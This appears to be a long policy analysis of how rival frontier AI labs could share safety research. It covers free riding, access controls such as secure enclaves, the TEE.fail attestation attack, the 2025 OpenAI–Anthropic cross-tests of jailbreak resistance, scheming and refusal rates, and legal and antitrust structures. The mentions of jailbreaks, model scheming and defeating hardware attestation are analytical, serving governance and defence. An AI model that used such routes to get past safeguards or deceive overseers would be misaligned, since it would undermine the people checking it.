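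Two labs that test each other might also go easy on each other, each hoping for a mild report in return. The theory of alliances mostly leaves out this temptation. Neither lab would be cheating its partner, so neither would have reason to complain, and the harm would fall on the public. Exchanging hostages would not prevent this, because neither lab would want to claim the other's.

Joint research on published methods or small models is much safer for the labs. Each lab exposes some unpublished ideas, and perhaps a hint of what it is working on, but no valuable model. Effort is as hard to judge as in any research, but if the team publishes its code and uses models that anyone can run, partners can repeat the experiments and at least catch invented results. Specificity is low because researchers can use their new skills in other work. Interdependence is higher if the labs build one tool together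 than if they run separate experiments.

A lab that free rides on this research mainly saves its researchers' time. If the results are public, the lab would get them whether or not it contributed. This limits what a lab can take by cheating, but it also gives every lab a reason to let others do the work.

Some safety questions have to be studied on a frontier model, because a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. A tool that reads a model's internal activity also needs access to the model's weights or to detailed records of that activity. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without having paid to train it. Even without a copy, a visiting researcher might learn how the lab designs and trains its models.

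Shirking is very hard to detect here because the lab that owns the model knows far more about it than its partners. It could provide an older version or leave out the most important training details. The investment can be highly specific, since a tool built for one lab's architecture may need extensive changes to work on another's. The work is reciprocal because each finding changes which part of the model the researchers need to see next. All the hazards that favour a joint venture are therefore present. However, the main secrets also fall within the project's purpose, which is the hazard a joint venture handles least well.

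The labs' existing arrangements deal mainly with reports and standards, which is consistent with Oxley's suggestion that firms may narrow a project instead of adopting a stronger structure. The Frontier Model Forum, however, says it keeps its scope narrow to bring together the teams working on a particular risk and spare them irrelevant information. Both reasons could be true, and the list of what members share is consistent with either.

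### When partners want the results to spread

Labs often want competitors to adopt their safety methods, because an accident at one lab could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or strict rules for all of them. But safety research can also improve a product or reveal how to build one. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as a way to make AI systems follow human wishes, and it also helped make chatbots popular. A tool that shows why a model deceives its users might also show why it makes programming mistakes. Competitors can use tests for dangerous abilities to learn which abilities are within reach.

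Suppose lab A finds a method that makes models both safer and more useful. If a competitor adopts it, A gains 5 from the lower risk of an accident but loses 8 in sales to the improved product. Sharing would leave A worse off by 3, so it will keep the method to itself, even if the public would gain far more than that. If the method made the competitor's model safer but no more useful, A would gain 5 by sharing it. Labs therefore have the most reason to share methods with the least commercial value.

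Limits on the use of shared information help only if partners can apply them. The Forum's agreement lets members use shared information to generate artificial training data that addresses known safety gaps. A model trained on such data might also get better at following ordinary instructions, without its owner having broken any rule. Partners would struggle to say where the permitted use ended.

A lab may also gain from appearing to cooperate. Joining a safety body can reassure customers and persuade politicians that new laws are unnecessary, and the lab gets this benefit before anyone knows how much it has contributed. The Forum's original membership criteria, listed in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, included a strong commitment to safety and a willingness to contribute to joint work, which a lab can claim more easily than others can measure.

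A lab can use exemptions from a promise to share safety information to hide poor work and make a weak contribution look legitimate. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised transparency about their safety work. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) notes that the promise did not cover disclosures that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. A lab may also need such an exemption to protect real secrets.

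Outsiders may discover the difference late. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. The newspaper relied on internal emails, which partner labs would not normally see.

### The dispute over self-regulation

Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when caution costs them money. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Stan reported that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough.

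Smaller companies fear the opposite, that large labs will regulate too effectively in their own interest. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted the need for guardrails but objected to the dominant labs deciding who may write them. Rules drawn up with government can provoke similar complaints. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy around the administration's framework for frontier models.

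The companies reply that voluntary promises are only a first step. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the Joint Commitment a start and said, "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledged that the risks were real and that ways to address them were still under discussion. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered.

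Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose proposal inspired the Standards Authority, argues that industry would probably have to provide most of the money for large-scale testing, because it needs expensive computing power and highly paid experts. This is a good reason for companies to fund a testing body, but not for them to control it. A body that depends on the labs' yearly contributions may hesitate to punish the largest contributor, whereas a fee that every developer must pay would give none of them that leverage.

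Nvidia's Jensen Huang went further and said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". That claim is hard to reconcile with the labs' own behaviour. Thorough testing takes time, and a lab that tests for an extra month may lose customers to one that does not. A lab would have little need for a safety agreement with its competitors if safety work never put it at a disadvantage.

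Three bills pending in Congress would add the sanction that the voluntary arrangements lack. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

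The right to release a model would be a powerful hostage, since a lab could lose far more from a blocked release than from expulsion from the Forum. But the regulator would judge whether a model was safe, so a lab with a safe model could still send its weakest researchers to a joint project or copy a partner's methods. Even under such a law, labs that worked together would need their own safeguards against each other.

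## Limiting what partners can see and copy

A lab that worries about its partners can also show them less, either by narrowing the project so that the partners have less to share or by using technical controls that let a partner test a model without receiving a copy.

### Narrowing the project

*The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances* (Oxley and Sampson, 2004) studied the first approach in 208 R&D alliances that began in 1996. Each involved at least one company in telecommunications equipment or electronics, and the partners came from more than 20 countries. About 20% of the alliances were equity joint ventures and the rest were contracts.

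An alliance had narrow scope if the partners did only R&D together, and broad scope if they also manufactured or marketed together. Most (63%) were narrow, although combining R&D with manufacturing or marketing often gets a better product to market sooner. Oxley and Sampson argue that firms choose narrow scope because joint operations expose know-how embedded in their routines, whereas partners that only do research can often work separately and combine their results at the end. Even then, each partner will probably pick up hints about the other's strategy, learn how its own performance compares, and find out which of the other's staff are worth hiring.

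The coefficients imply the following chances that two firms would choose broad scope if they had no earlier alliance, an average overlap in patents, and a project that builds on existing technology. An industry leader is a firm on a magazine's list of the top 100 technology companies.

| Partners | Neither is an industry leader | At least one is a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Different countries and industries | 60% | 42% |
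| Same country, different industries | 38% | 23% |
| Same country and industry | 21% | 10% |

The effect of sharing a country is fairly clear (−0.553, standard error 0.191), but the effect of sharing an industry is less certain (−0.513, standard error 0.307). The leading American AI labs would belong in the bottom right cell.

Direct competitors mainly avoided joint marketing. The published averages imply that only 3 of the 28 alliances between firms in the same industry included marketing, compared with 55 of the other 180. Competitors did not avoid joint manufacturing, which 8 of the 28 included, compared with 32 of the other 180. Partners were more likely to manufacture together when their patents overlapped more, probably because they could understand each other's technology.

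Oxley and Sampson also estimated a model in which scope and structure can affect each other. Broad scope made a joint venture more likely (0.613, standard error 0.263), and vice versa (0.632, standard error 0.285). They conclude that firms can protect themselves either by forming a joint venture or by narrowing the project. The link between scope and structure held for joint manufacturing but was not clear for joint marketing. Firms seem to have managed the risks of joint manufacturing by forming joint ventures, and to have avoided the risks of joint marketing by marketing separately.

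Fear of competition law could also explain why rivals kept marketing separate. Oxley and Sampson doubt this, partly because American laws of 1984 and 1993 had reduced the legal risks of joint research and production. But those laws did not give the same protection to joint marketing, which is what competitors avoided. Oxley and Sampson also argue that authorities watch joint ventures more closely than contracts, so worried competitors would mainly have avoided joint ventures. In their basic model of the choice between joint ventures and contracts, firms in the same industry did use fewer joint ventures (−1.243, standard error 0.588). The legal explanation is therefore stronger than they allow. The study records only what firms chose, so it cannot show how much knowledge narrow projects protected.

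Lioukas and Reuer (2020), in *Choosing Between Safeguards*, likewise note that firms can make a transaction less hazardous instead of governing it more tightly. In the earlier cost lines, the joint venture was the cheapest structure at *k* = 3, with a cost of 7. If narrowing the project halves *k* to 1.5, a contract costs 5.25. The partners gain by narrowing the project if the value they give up, plus the cost of any access controls, is less than the 1.75 saved.

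### Sharing a model without handing it over

Manufacturers that run a factory together can hardly avoid showing each other how they work, but an AI lab has at least five ways to let a partner use a model without sharing the weights.

| Form of access | What the partner can learn | What stays hidden | Main cost | What the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | The model's answers and weaknesses | Weights, internal activity and training methods | Usage fees | The tester's promise not to train on the answers |
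| Queries with some safeguards relaxed | How the model behaves without its outer filters | The same | Vetting testers and securing their accounts | The tester's care with the account and with dangerous answers |
| On-site or clean-room work | Whatever the owner shows, possibly including internals | Material outside the agreed work | Supervision and delay | The visitors' discretion |
| Secure enclave | The agreed outputs | Weights, and individual answers if only scores come out | Special hardware and code review | The chip maker and the approved code |
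| Encrypted computation | The agreed outputs | Weights, prompts or both, depending on the method | Very slow computing | The cryptography and, in some methods, separate operators |

With query access, the tester sends prompts through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the owner's servers. This also puts the tester at risk, because the owner can record the prompts and train its next model to pass those particular tests.

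Developers usually add filters to a commercial model to block dangerous requests. A tester whose requests never get past the filters learns little about what the model would do for an attacker who bypassed them. The developer can turn off some filters for the tester's account, but anyone who steals the login then gets the less protected version too.

On-site work suits research on a model's internal activity. Visiting researchers use the owner's computers in a room with no outside connection, and the owner checks their notes and results before they leave. These controls make it hard to copy the weights, but they cannot stop visitors from remembering a training method. The visiting lab can reduce that risk by sending only safety researchers who do not build its commercial models.

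Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The chip creates a secure enclave, an area of encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read. Suppose lab B wants to test lab A's model. The labs agree on a program that loads the model, runs B's tests and releases only the total scores. In a step called remote attestation, the chip then signs a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Each lab checks the fingerprint before sending the key that unlocks its files. B can then test the model without seeing A's weights or revealing its tests to A.

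The labs still have to trust the hardware. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server can extract the keys that Intel's chips use for attestation. An attacker with those keys could make an unprotected machine pass as a secure one. Competing labs would therefore be safer using a neutral data centre than letting one of them host the machine.

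Encrypted computation does not need a trusted chip. In one method, secret sharing, the owner splits each weight into random-looking parts and gives each part to a computer run by a different organisation. A weight of 7 might become 12 and −5. To multiply it by 3, one computer calculates 36 and the other −15, and the results add up to 21. Neither operator can work out the weight from one part alone, but they could recover it by combining their parts.

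The computers can do simple multiplication easily, but they have to exchange messages for other steps, and a large model has an enormous number of those. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets one computer calculate directly on encrypted data. Both methods can be thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, so they suit small models and short checks better than a full evaluation of a frontier model.

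### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic used the first two forms of access when they tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own internal safety tests on models the other had released, and both relaxed some external safeguards. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

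| OpenAI's tests | What they examined | Results for the Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model puts system instructions ahead of conflicting user requests | The best results, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaks | Whether users can get round safeguards trained into the model | Generally weaker than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Whether a model invents facts when it cannot look them up | Refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but hallucinated more |
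| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people or pursues hidden aims | Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

Anthropic found o3 robust in a range of difficult situations, but it also found weaknesses in OpenAI's models, including cooperation with users who wanted to misuse them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both labs found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, however, the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off.

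The tests did not compare the labs' models on equal terms. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for prompts that defeated particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then gave Claude the same prompts. Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. A lab that uses its existing tests on a competitor's models can therefore unintentionally make them look safer than they are.

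The form of access protected both labs because each exposed little that a paying customer could not already see. Each lab could also close an account that broke its terms of service, as Anthropic did in the month the results came out. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic could do this without going to court, but it could not recover anything OpenAI had already learned.

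Because the labs tested only released models, neither could warn the other before a launch, and OpenAI had already introduced GPT-5 by the time it published the results on 27 August. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run but thought common tools and standards would make the next round easier.

### Later plans for outside testing

The two labs discussed a more formal arrangement in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September. A Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each lab would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. If that promise covered the models' answers, it would have made distillation harder but also left a tester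 without evidence if the other lab disputed its findings.

The labs abandoned the deal after it had reached the contract stage, for unknown reasons. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests two obstacles, distillation and legal liability. If a lab released a model after a competitor had warned it in writing, anyone who later sued could use the warning as evidence. Labs that stayed out of the testing would avoid this risk, so Ehsan doubts that voluntary testing can last. The 2025 exercise shows that liability does not always prevent such testing, but a warning about a model already on sale is less awkward than one that arrives the week before a launch.

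Elon Musk, whose own AI models compete with both labs', wants rival companies to test each other's models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in July 2026 that Musk also wanted the leading companies to discuss safety every few weeks (*Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September, Musk proposed that each company open its API to competitors before a launch so they could run their own tests (李, *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*). He compared this to proofreading, because authors stop noticing their own mistakes. The companies would audit records of the testers' activity to deter distillation.

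Such records would expose a tester that asked thousands of questions unrelated to safety, but would be less useful against one that asked only legitimate questions and later trained a model on the answers.

An independent evaluator has less to gain from copying, since it does not sell a competing model. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator that tests several labs' unreleased models also holds secrets from all of them, so a single leak could do more damage.

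*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the three labs behind the planned Standards Authority have discussed having it do some of this testing itself. If it did, its staff could see each lab's models without showing them to the other labs, provided the staff were not on loan from the labs.

### The hazards that remain

Access controls work best against the theft of weights and of files unrelated to the project. They protect less well against distillation and the reuse of methods that people remember, and they do little to make a partner contribute honestly.

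An owner can limit distillation by capping the number of prompts a tester can send, but a low cap makes rare failures harder to find. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 prompts on average, a tester limited to 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing the failure and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The answers to that many prompts would also be useful training data for distillation.

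A secure enclave that releases only scores largely removes this problem, but it can hide mistakes in the scoring. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader. If the labs had seen only the scores, they might have drawn the wrong conclusion. They could let an independent reviewer read a sample of the answers inside the enclave, but they would then have to trust one more person.

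Research on a model's internals needs deeper access, though limits on how much data can leave the enclave still protect the weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills a terabyte, so a thief who could extract only one megabyte a day would need more than 2,700 years to copy it. But a valuable training method might fit on one page, and a researcher who worked it out could remember it.

The owner can also disclose selectively, because it decides which model to submit. Attestation can help a little, since a fingerprint of the weights identifies the version that the partner tested. If the owner later runs its public service in an enclave too, customers can check that they are getting the same version. But the partner cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the owner has a more dangerous model that it never submitted.

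Stricter access controls can make free riding easier. If an enclave hides lab B's tests from lab A, A cannot tell whether B supplied its best tests or an old set that every model passes. The labs could let a trusted outsider inspect the tests, or plant known flaws in a model and see whether B finds them. Someone would still need the authority to order these checks and penalise a lab that failed them.

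## Legal forms for a jointly owned safety research body

A jointly controlled body could have that authority. Its legal form would determine who runs it, who owns its discoveries, and whether a lab would lose anything by cheating.

American law offers six main options. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) write most of its rules in an operating agreement. A stock corporation has a more standard structure, in which shareholders elect directors. A public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI adopted in 2025, is a variant of the stock corporation. A nonprofit has no owners, and can be a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code or a trade association under section 501(c)(6), like the Frontier Model Forum. The labs could also form a consortium by contract, without creating a separate entity.

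### Six forms compared

These tables give the usual position, following Delaware law where the rules vary by state.

| Form | Owners or members | Who chooses the board | Directors' duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | Members, who share its profits | Whoever the operating agreement names; a board is optional | The agreement can remove most duties, but not basic good faith |
| Stock corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders | Care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders |
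| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders | To balance profit, the people it affects and its public purpose |
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | No owners; may have voting members | Members or the existing board | Care and loyalty to the charity and its mission |
| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | No owners; companies join and pay dues | Usually the members | Care and loyalty to the association |
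| Contractual consortium | Partners, with no entity to own | No board; usually a steering committee | Only those in the contract, plus good faith |

| Form | Federal tax | Who owns the results | How new members join | Who gets what remains after debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | Members normally pay tax on its profits | The LLC, unless members agree otherwise | With every member's consent, unless the agreement sets another rule | Members |
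| Stock corporation | 21% on profits, and often tax on dividends | The company | By buying shares | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Same as a stock corporation | The company | By buying shares | Shareholders |
| Charity | None on income from its charitable work | The charity, for public benefit | As the bylaws provide | Another charity or a government |
| Trade association | None on dues, which members can usually deduct | The association | As the bylaws provide | Whoever the bylaws name, possibly the members |
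| Contractual consortium | Each partner pays its own | Usually the inventor, or the partners jointly | By amending the contract | Each partner keeps its own assets |

Directors' duties matter because lab employees would probably sit on the board. In a stock corporation, these directors would have to put the venture first when making its decisions and could not pass its secrets to their employers. An LLC agreement can waive this duty of loyalty, which makes it easier to find directors but removes a restraint on opportunism.

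A public benefit corporation's stated purpose gives the public limited protection, because only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting it, and they normally need at least 2% of the shares. If the labs owned all the shares and tacitly agreed to be lenient with one another, no outsider could sue to enforce the purpose.

Under Treasury rules, a research organisation does not qualify as a charity if it works only for the companies that created it, or if it keeps most of its patents and processes from the public. A charity with only a few corporate donors may count as a private foundation. Tax law then penalises most business between the foundation and its large donors, so a lab that is a large donor could give it computing power but not sell it any.

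A trade association can keep more of its work within its membership, but it has to promote the interests of an industry, not just perform services for particular companies. A contractual consortium avoids these limits. However, if the partners run a business together for profit, a court may treat them as a general partnership and hold each one liable for all the partnership's debts.

### Control without a residual claim

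A nonprofit has a board, managers and staff, so it can provide the hierarchical control of a joint venture. But nobody has a residual claim on it, except that a trade association's members might receive something if it closed. The partners therefore have no equity to serve as a hostage. In the earlier condition for keeping a promise, *G* ≤ *sD* + *ph*, the ownership share *s* is zero, so only the separate hostage *h* is left to deter cheating.

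Choosing a company instead of a nonprofit would add little protection against cheating if safety research earns no revenue. Suppose six labs each put 40 into a company that spends all 240 on research and publishes the results. Its shares are worth nothing at the end, however good the research was. In the earlier six-owner example, a cheating lab expected to lose 10 through its shares and 5 through its hostage. Here it would lose only the 5, as it would in a nonprofit. Cheating might also leave it with worse safety methods, but that would be true under any legal form.

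The company's shares would matter more if it sold tests or licensed monitoring tools, but its owners would then gain by charging other developers high prices or withholding a safety method from those that did not pay. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that people often prefer nonprofits when they cannot judge the quality of what they are paying for, because no owner can keep the money saved by doing the work badly. The public cannot judge the quality of the safety tests it relies on either, so a nonprofit's lack of an owner entitled to its profits is partly an advantage.

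### Four precedents

A group of computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982 as a for-profit company in which they held shares. Each had a seat on the board and chose which research programmes to pay for. Bobby Ray Inman, the first chief executive, turned down many of the researchers they offered and recruited elsewhere. Owning shares was evidently not enough to make the companies send their best people, although Inman limited the damage by refusing weaker candidates. The board voted to dissolve MCC in 2000.

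Intel, AMD and Motorola formed EUV LLC in 1997 to develop a way to print smaller circuits on chips using extreme ultraviolet light. Micron, Infineon and IBM joined later. The members put in about $250 million, most of which paid for work at three US government laboratories. The LLC could license the resulting technology to equipment makers, so its members had a commercially valuable claim. They also revealed relatively little to one another because government scientists did much of the research. A safety venture could use outside scientists more easily than it could earn licensing income.

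SEMATECH, a nonprofit that 14 American chip makers founded in 1987, had no equity to bind its members, so it relied on contributions that were easy to check. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales each year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and the federal government added about $100 million a year until 1996. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for six to 30 months each.

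These payments did not make members willing to share everything. SEMATECH shifted from research on its members' manufacturing processes, which they guarded closely, to helping their equipment suppliers. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in the early 1990s. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership cut companies' total R&D spending by about 9%. For chip makers, this may have meant less duplicated work, but an AI lab that cut its own safety team after joining a joint one could leave its models no safer than before.

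Government funding may help keep a joint research venture stable. *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures*, by Dyer and Powell, draws on interviews with participants in 18 research ventures in car manufacturing technology, each with two to 21 members. Each venture had invested at least $5 million, about half of it from a federal programme. Participants thought the programme increased top managers' commitment and kept projects stable, though companies then found it harder to redirect their resources. They also considered professional project managers worth the high cost.

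Ventures that included direct competitors or had more than eight members were less successful. Dyer and Powell add that collaboration between competitors might go either very well or very badly. The evidence is tentative because it consists of participants' opinions, 12 of the projects were unfinished, and members of the same venture sometimes disagreed sharply about its success.

FINRA is a nonprofit that has authority over its member brokerage firms, although they do not own it. Its board must have more public members than industry members, and the firms elect only seven of its governors. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A voluntary AI body would not face this limit, but only because expelling a lab would not put it out of business.

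### Substitutes for equity

In a nonprofit, the most direct substitute for equity is a deposit that a lab forfeits if it cheats. If cheating gains a lab 30 and the chance of detection is one half, each lab has to deposit 60. The deposit was only 40 in the earlier company with six owners because shares supplied part of the deterrent. If the chance of detection falls to a quarter, the nonprofit's deposit has to be 120.

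A court might not enforce that larger deposit. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty out of proportion to the likely harm, which is 60 in this example. Better detection therefore helps partly because it allows a deposit small enough to be enforceable.

The labs would also have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If it went to the other five labs, each would gain 12 from a finding of breach, even a false one. An unrelated charity would be a safer recipient, and an independent arbitrator should decide whether a breach occurred. The labs could keep the deposits in escrow so that the research body had no reason to want a finding of breach.

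Prepaid funding protects the work from a lab that threatens to stop paying. But it is weaker as a deterrent to misconduct, since the lab doesn't get the money back even if it behaves. Suppose a lab pays 30 in advance for three years and the others expel it after one. It loses the benefit of the 20 it paid for the last two years only if members get something that outsiders do not, such as early access to results or a say over which questions to study.

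A lab that contributes computing power from its own data centre can cut it off, and may learn about the others' experiments from how they use it. Credits with an outside cloud company would avoid this, except that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own stakes in frontier labs. The body could instead buy its own chips with the labs' money and resell them if the project closed.

A lab could also assign patents to the body and receive a licence that lasts as long as it keeps its promises. The patents work as a hostage if the lab needs the technology in its products. Many safety methods are hard to patent, so the labs would probably have to contribute patents on more commercial technology, which they would be reluctant to do.

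None of these substitutes motivates researchers to do good work the way a share of profits might. A deposit deters only provable breaches, and mediocre research is rarely one. MCC dealt with that problem more directly by letting its chief executive reject a parent's candidates, and a nonprofit can do the same.

### Proposals for pooled safety research

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 avoid ownership by the AI labs. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed a large public laboratory. CERN is the particle physics centre that European governments run jointly. Governments would be the proposed laboratory's main backers, so it would not bind the AI labs to one another, but as an independent body it could study problems that companies neglect.

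The Alignment Project, a smaller scheme, already pools money from competitors. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 to fund outside research on keeping AI systems under control, with Anthropic and Amazon among its backers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. Because the companies do not have to open their models to one another, the scheme avoids most of the appropriation hazard, but they still have an incentive to free ride on each other's funding.

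The Standards Authority that the leading American labs are planning would not be a research laboratory.

### US competition law

Competition law applies to cooperation between rivals under any of these forms, including a charity. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can then show that the agreement also helps competition, but the plaintiff can still win by proving that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

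Under antitrust law, safety does not automatically count as a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because accepting it would have meant treating competition itself as harmful. Labs that jointly develop a better test can argue that the test improves their products, but labs that agree to delay a release have a harder case because they are arguing that competing to release models is dangerous.

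Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research in 1984 and extended the law to joint production in the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. One reason, recorded in the U.S. Code, was that businesses may have wrongly believed antitrust law hindered useful cooperation. The Act defines a joint venture broadly enough to include research under a contract, so labs do not need to form a company to benefit.

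The Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to covered ventures, and lets a venture that defeats a baseless claim recover its legal fees. These protections are automatic, but to limit damages, the partners must notify the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, according to the department's enforcement manual. A successful plaintiff can then recover only its actual loss, plus interest and costs, instead of three times the loss. For a loss of $100 million, notification would save the partners nearly $200 million.

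The Act excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the research does not reasonably require, and most agreements that restrict what each company sells. It would therefore not cover a joint promise to delay new models. To guard against appropriation, the partners may restrict one another's outside research, but only where this is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of the venture's results or of confidential information that a partner contributed.

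Since 2004, the Act has also covered organisations that develop standards, but its limit on damages protects only the organisation, not competing companies that help write the standards. Members of the planned Standards Authority could therefore still face triple damages.

Partners have had little official guidance since December 2024, when the US antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under those guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a research venture over its effect on innovation if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. A body that included every frontier lab might have failed that test, although failing it did not make a venture illegal.

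The DOJ and FTC said their competitor collaboration guidelines had become unreliable, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a legal alert. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, blamed the withdrawal of the guidelines on "spite and resentment" and said it had left millions of businesses without guidance. The agencies asked for public comments on new guidance by April 2026 and were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

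Companies may also have to notify the agencies before forming a large joint company. American rules exempt the formation of charities and trade associations, which gives a nonprofit a small practical advantage.

### European rules

A European Union regulation in force since 2023 exempts many research agreements from the ban on agreements that restrict competition. Competitors qualify only if their combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25%, a limit the leading AI labs would probably exceed. All partners must have full access to the final results, and they may not stop one another from doing research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work ends.

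An agreement above the 25% limit can still be lawful if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves enough competition. The labs would have to judge this themselves and would bear the burden of proof if challenged.

EU merger control applies to a new joint venture only if it operates as an independent business on a lasting basis and its parents are large enough. A laboratory that worked only for its parents would not count as an independent business. Some countries, including Germany, review joint ventures that fall outside the EU definition.

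### Whether the labs need an exemption

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. He pointed to airlines as companies that help one another with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just taken a more cautious view, writing that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

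Three days after Lehane spoke, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for triple damages, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Because the case concerns an alleged slowdown, it offers little guidance on whether a joint laboratory would be lawful, but lawyers may now advise labs to put less in writing about either kind of arrangement.

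Critics suspect that the companies want an antitrust exemption for commercial reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' approach "moat-digging", meaning it would keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). These criticisms are aimed mainly at a coordinated slowdown and have much less force against shared research whose results anyone can use.

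Many antitrust specialists would prefer guidance to a new law. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of an expert panel opposed a formal exemption, and several suggested that the Justice Department issue a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert warned that some industries had used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another supported an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

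The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would create an antitrust exemption allowing companies to exchange information, staff, data and hardware to reduce listed risks, including weapons development, loss of human control and the theft of models. Companies could also agree to delay a model, but only after giving the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. Supporters tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In September, Claims Journal rated as slim the chance that any AI proposal would pass by the end of the year.

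The exemption would cover only cooperation whose exclusive purpose is security, with at most an insubstantial part serving other ends, and the companies would have to prove this in court. A shared tool for detecting stolen model weights should qualify, but a training method that made models more useful as well as safer might not.

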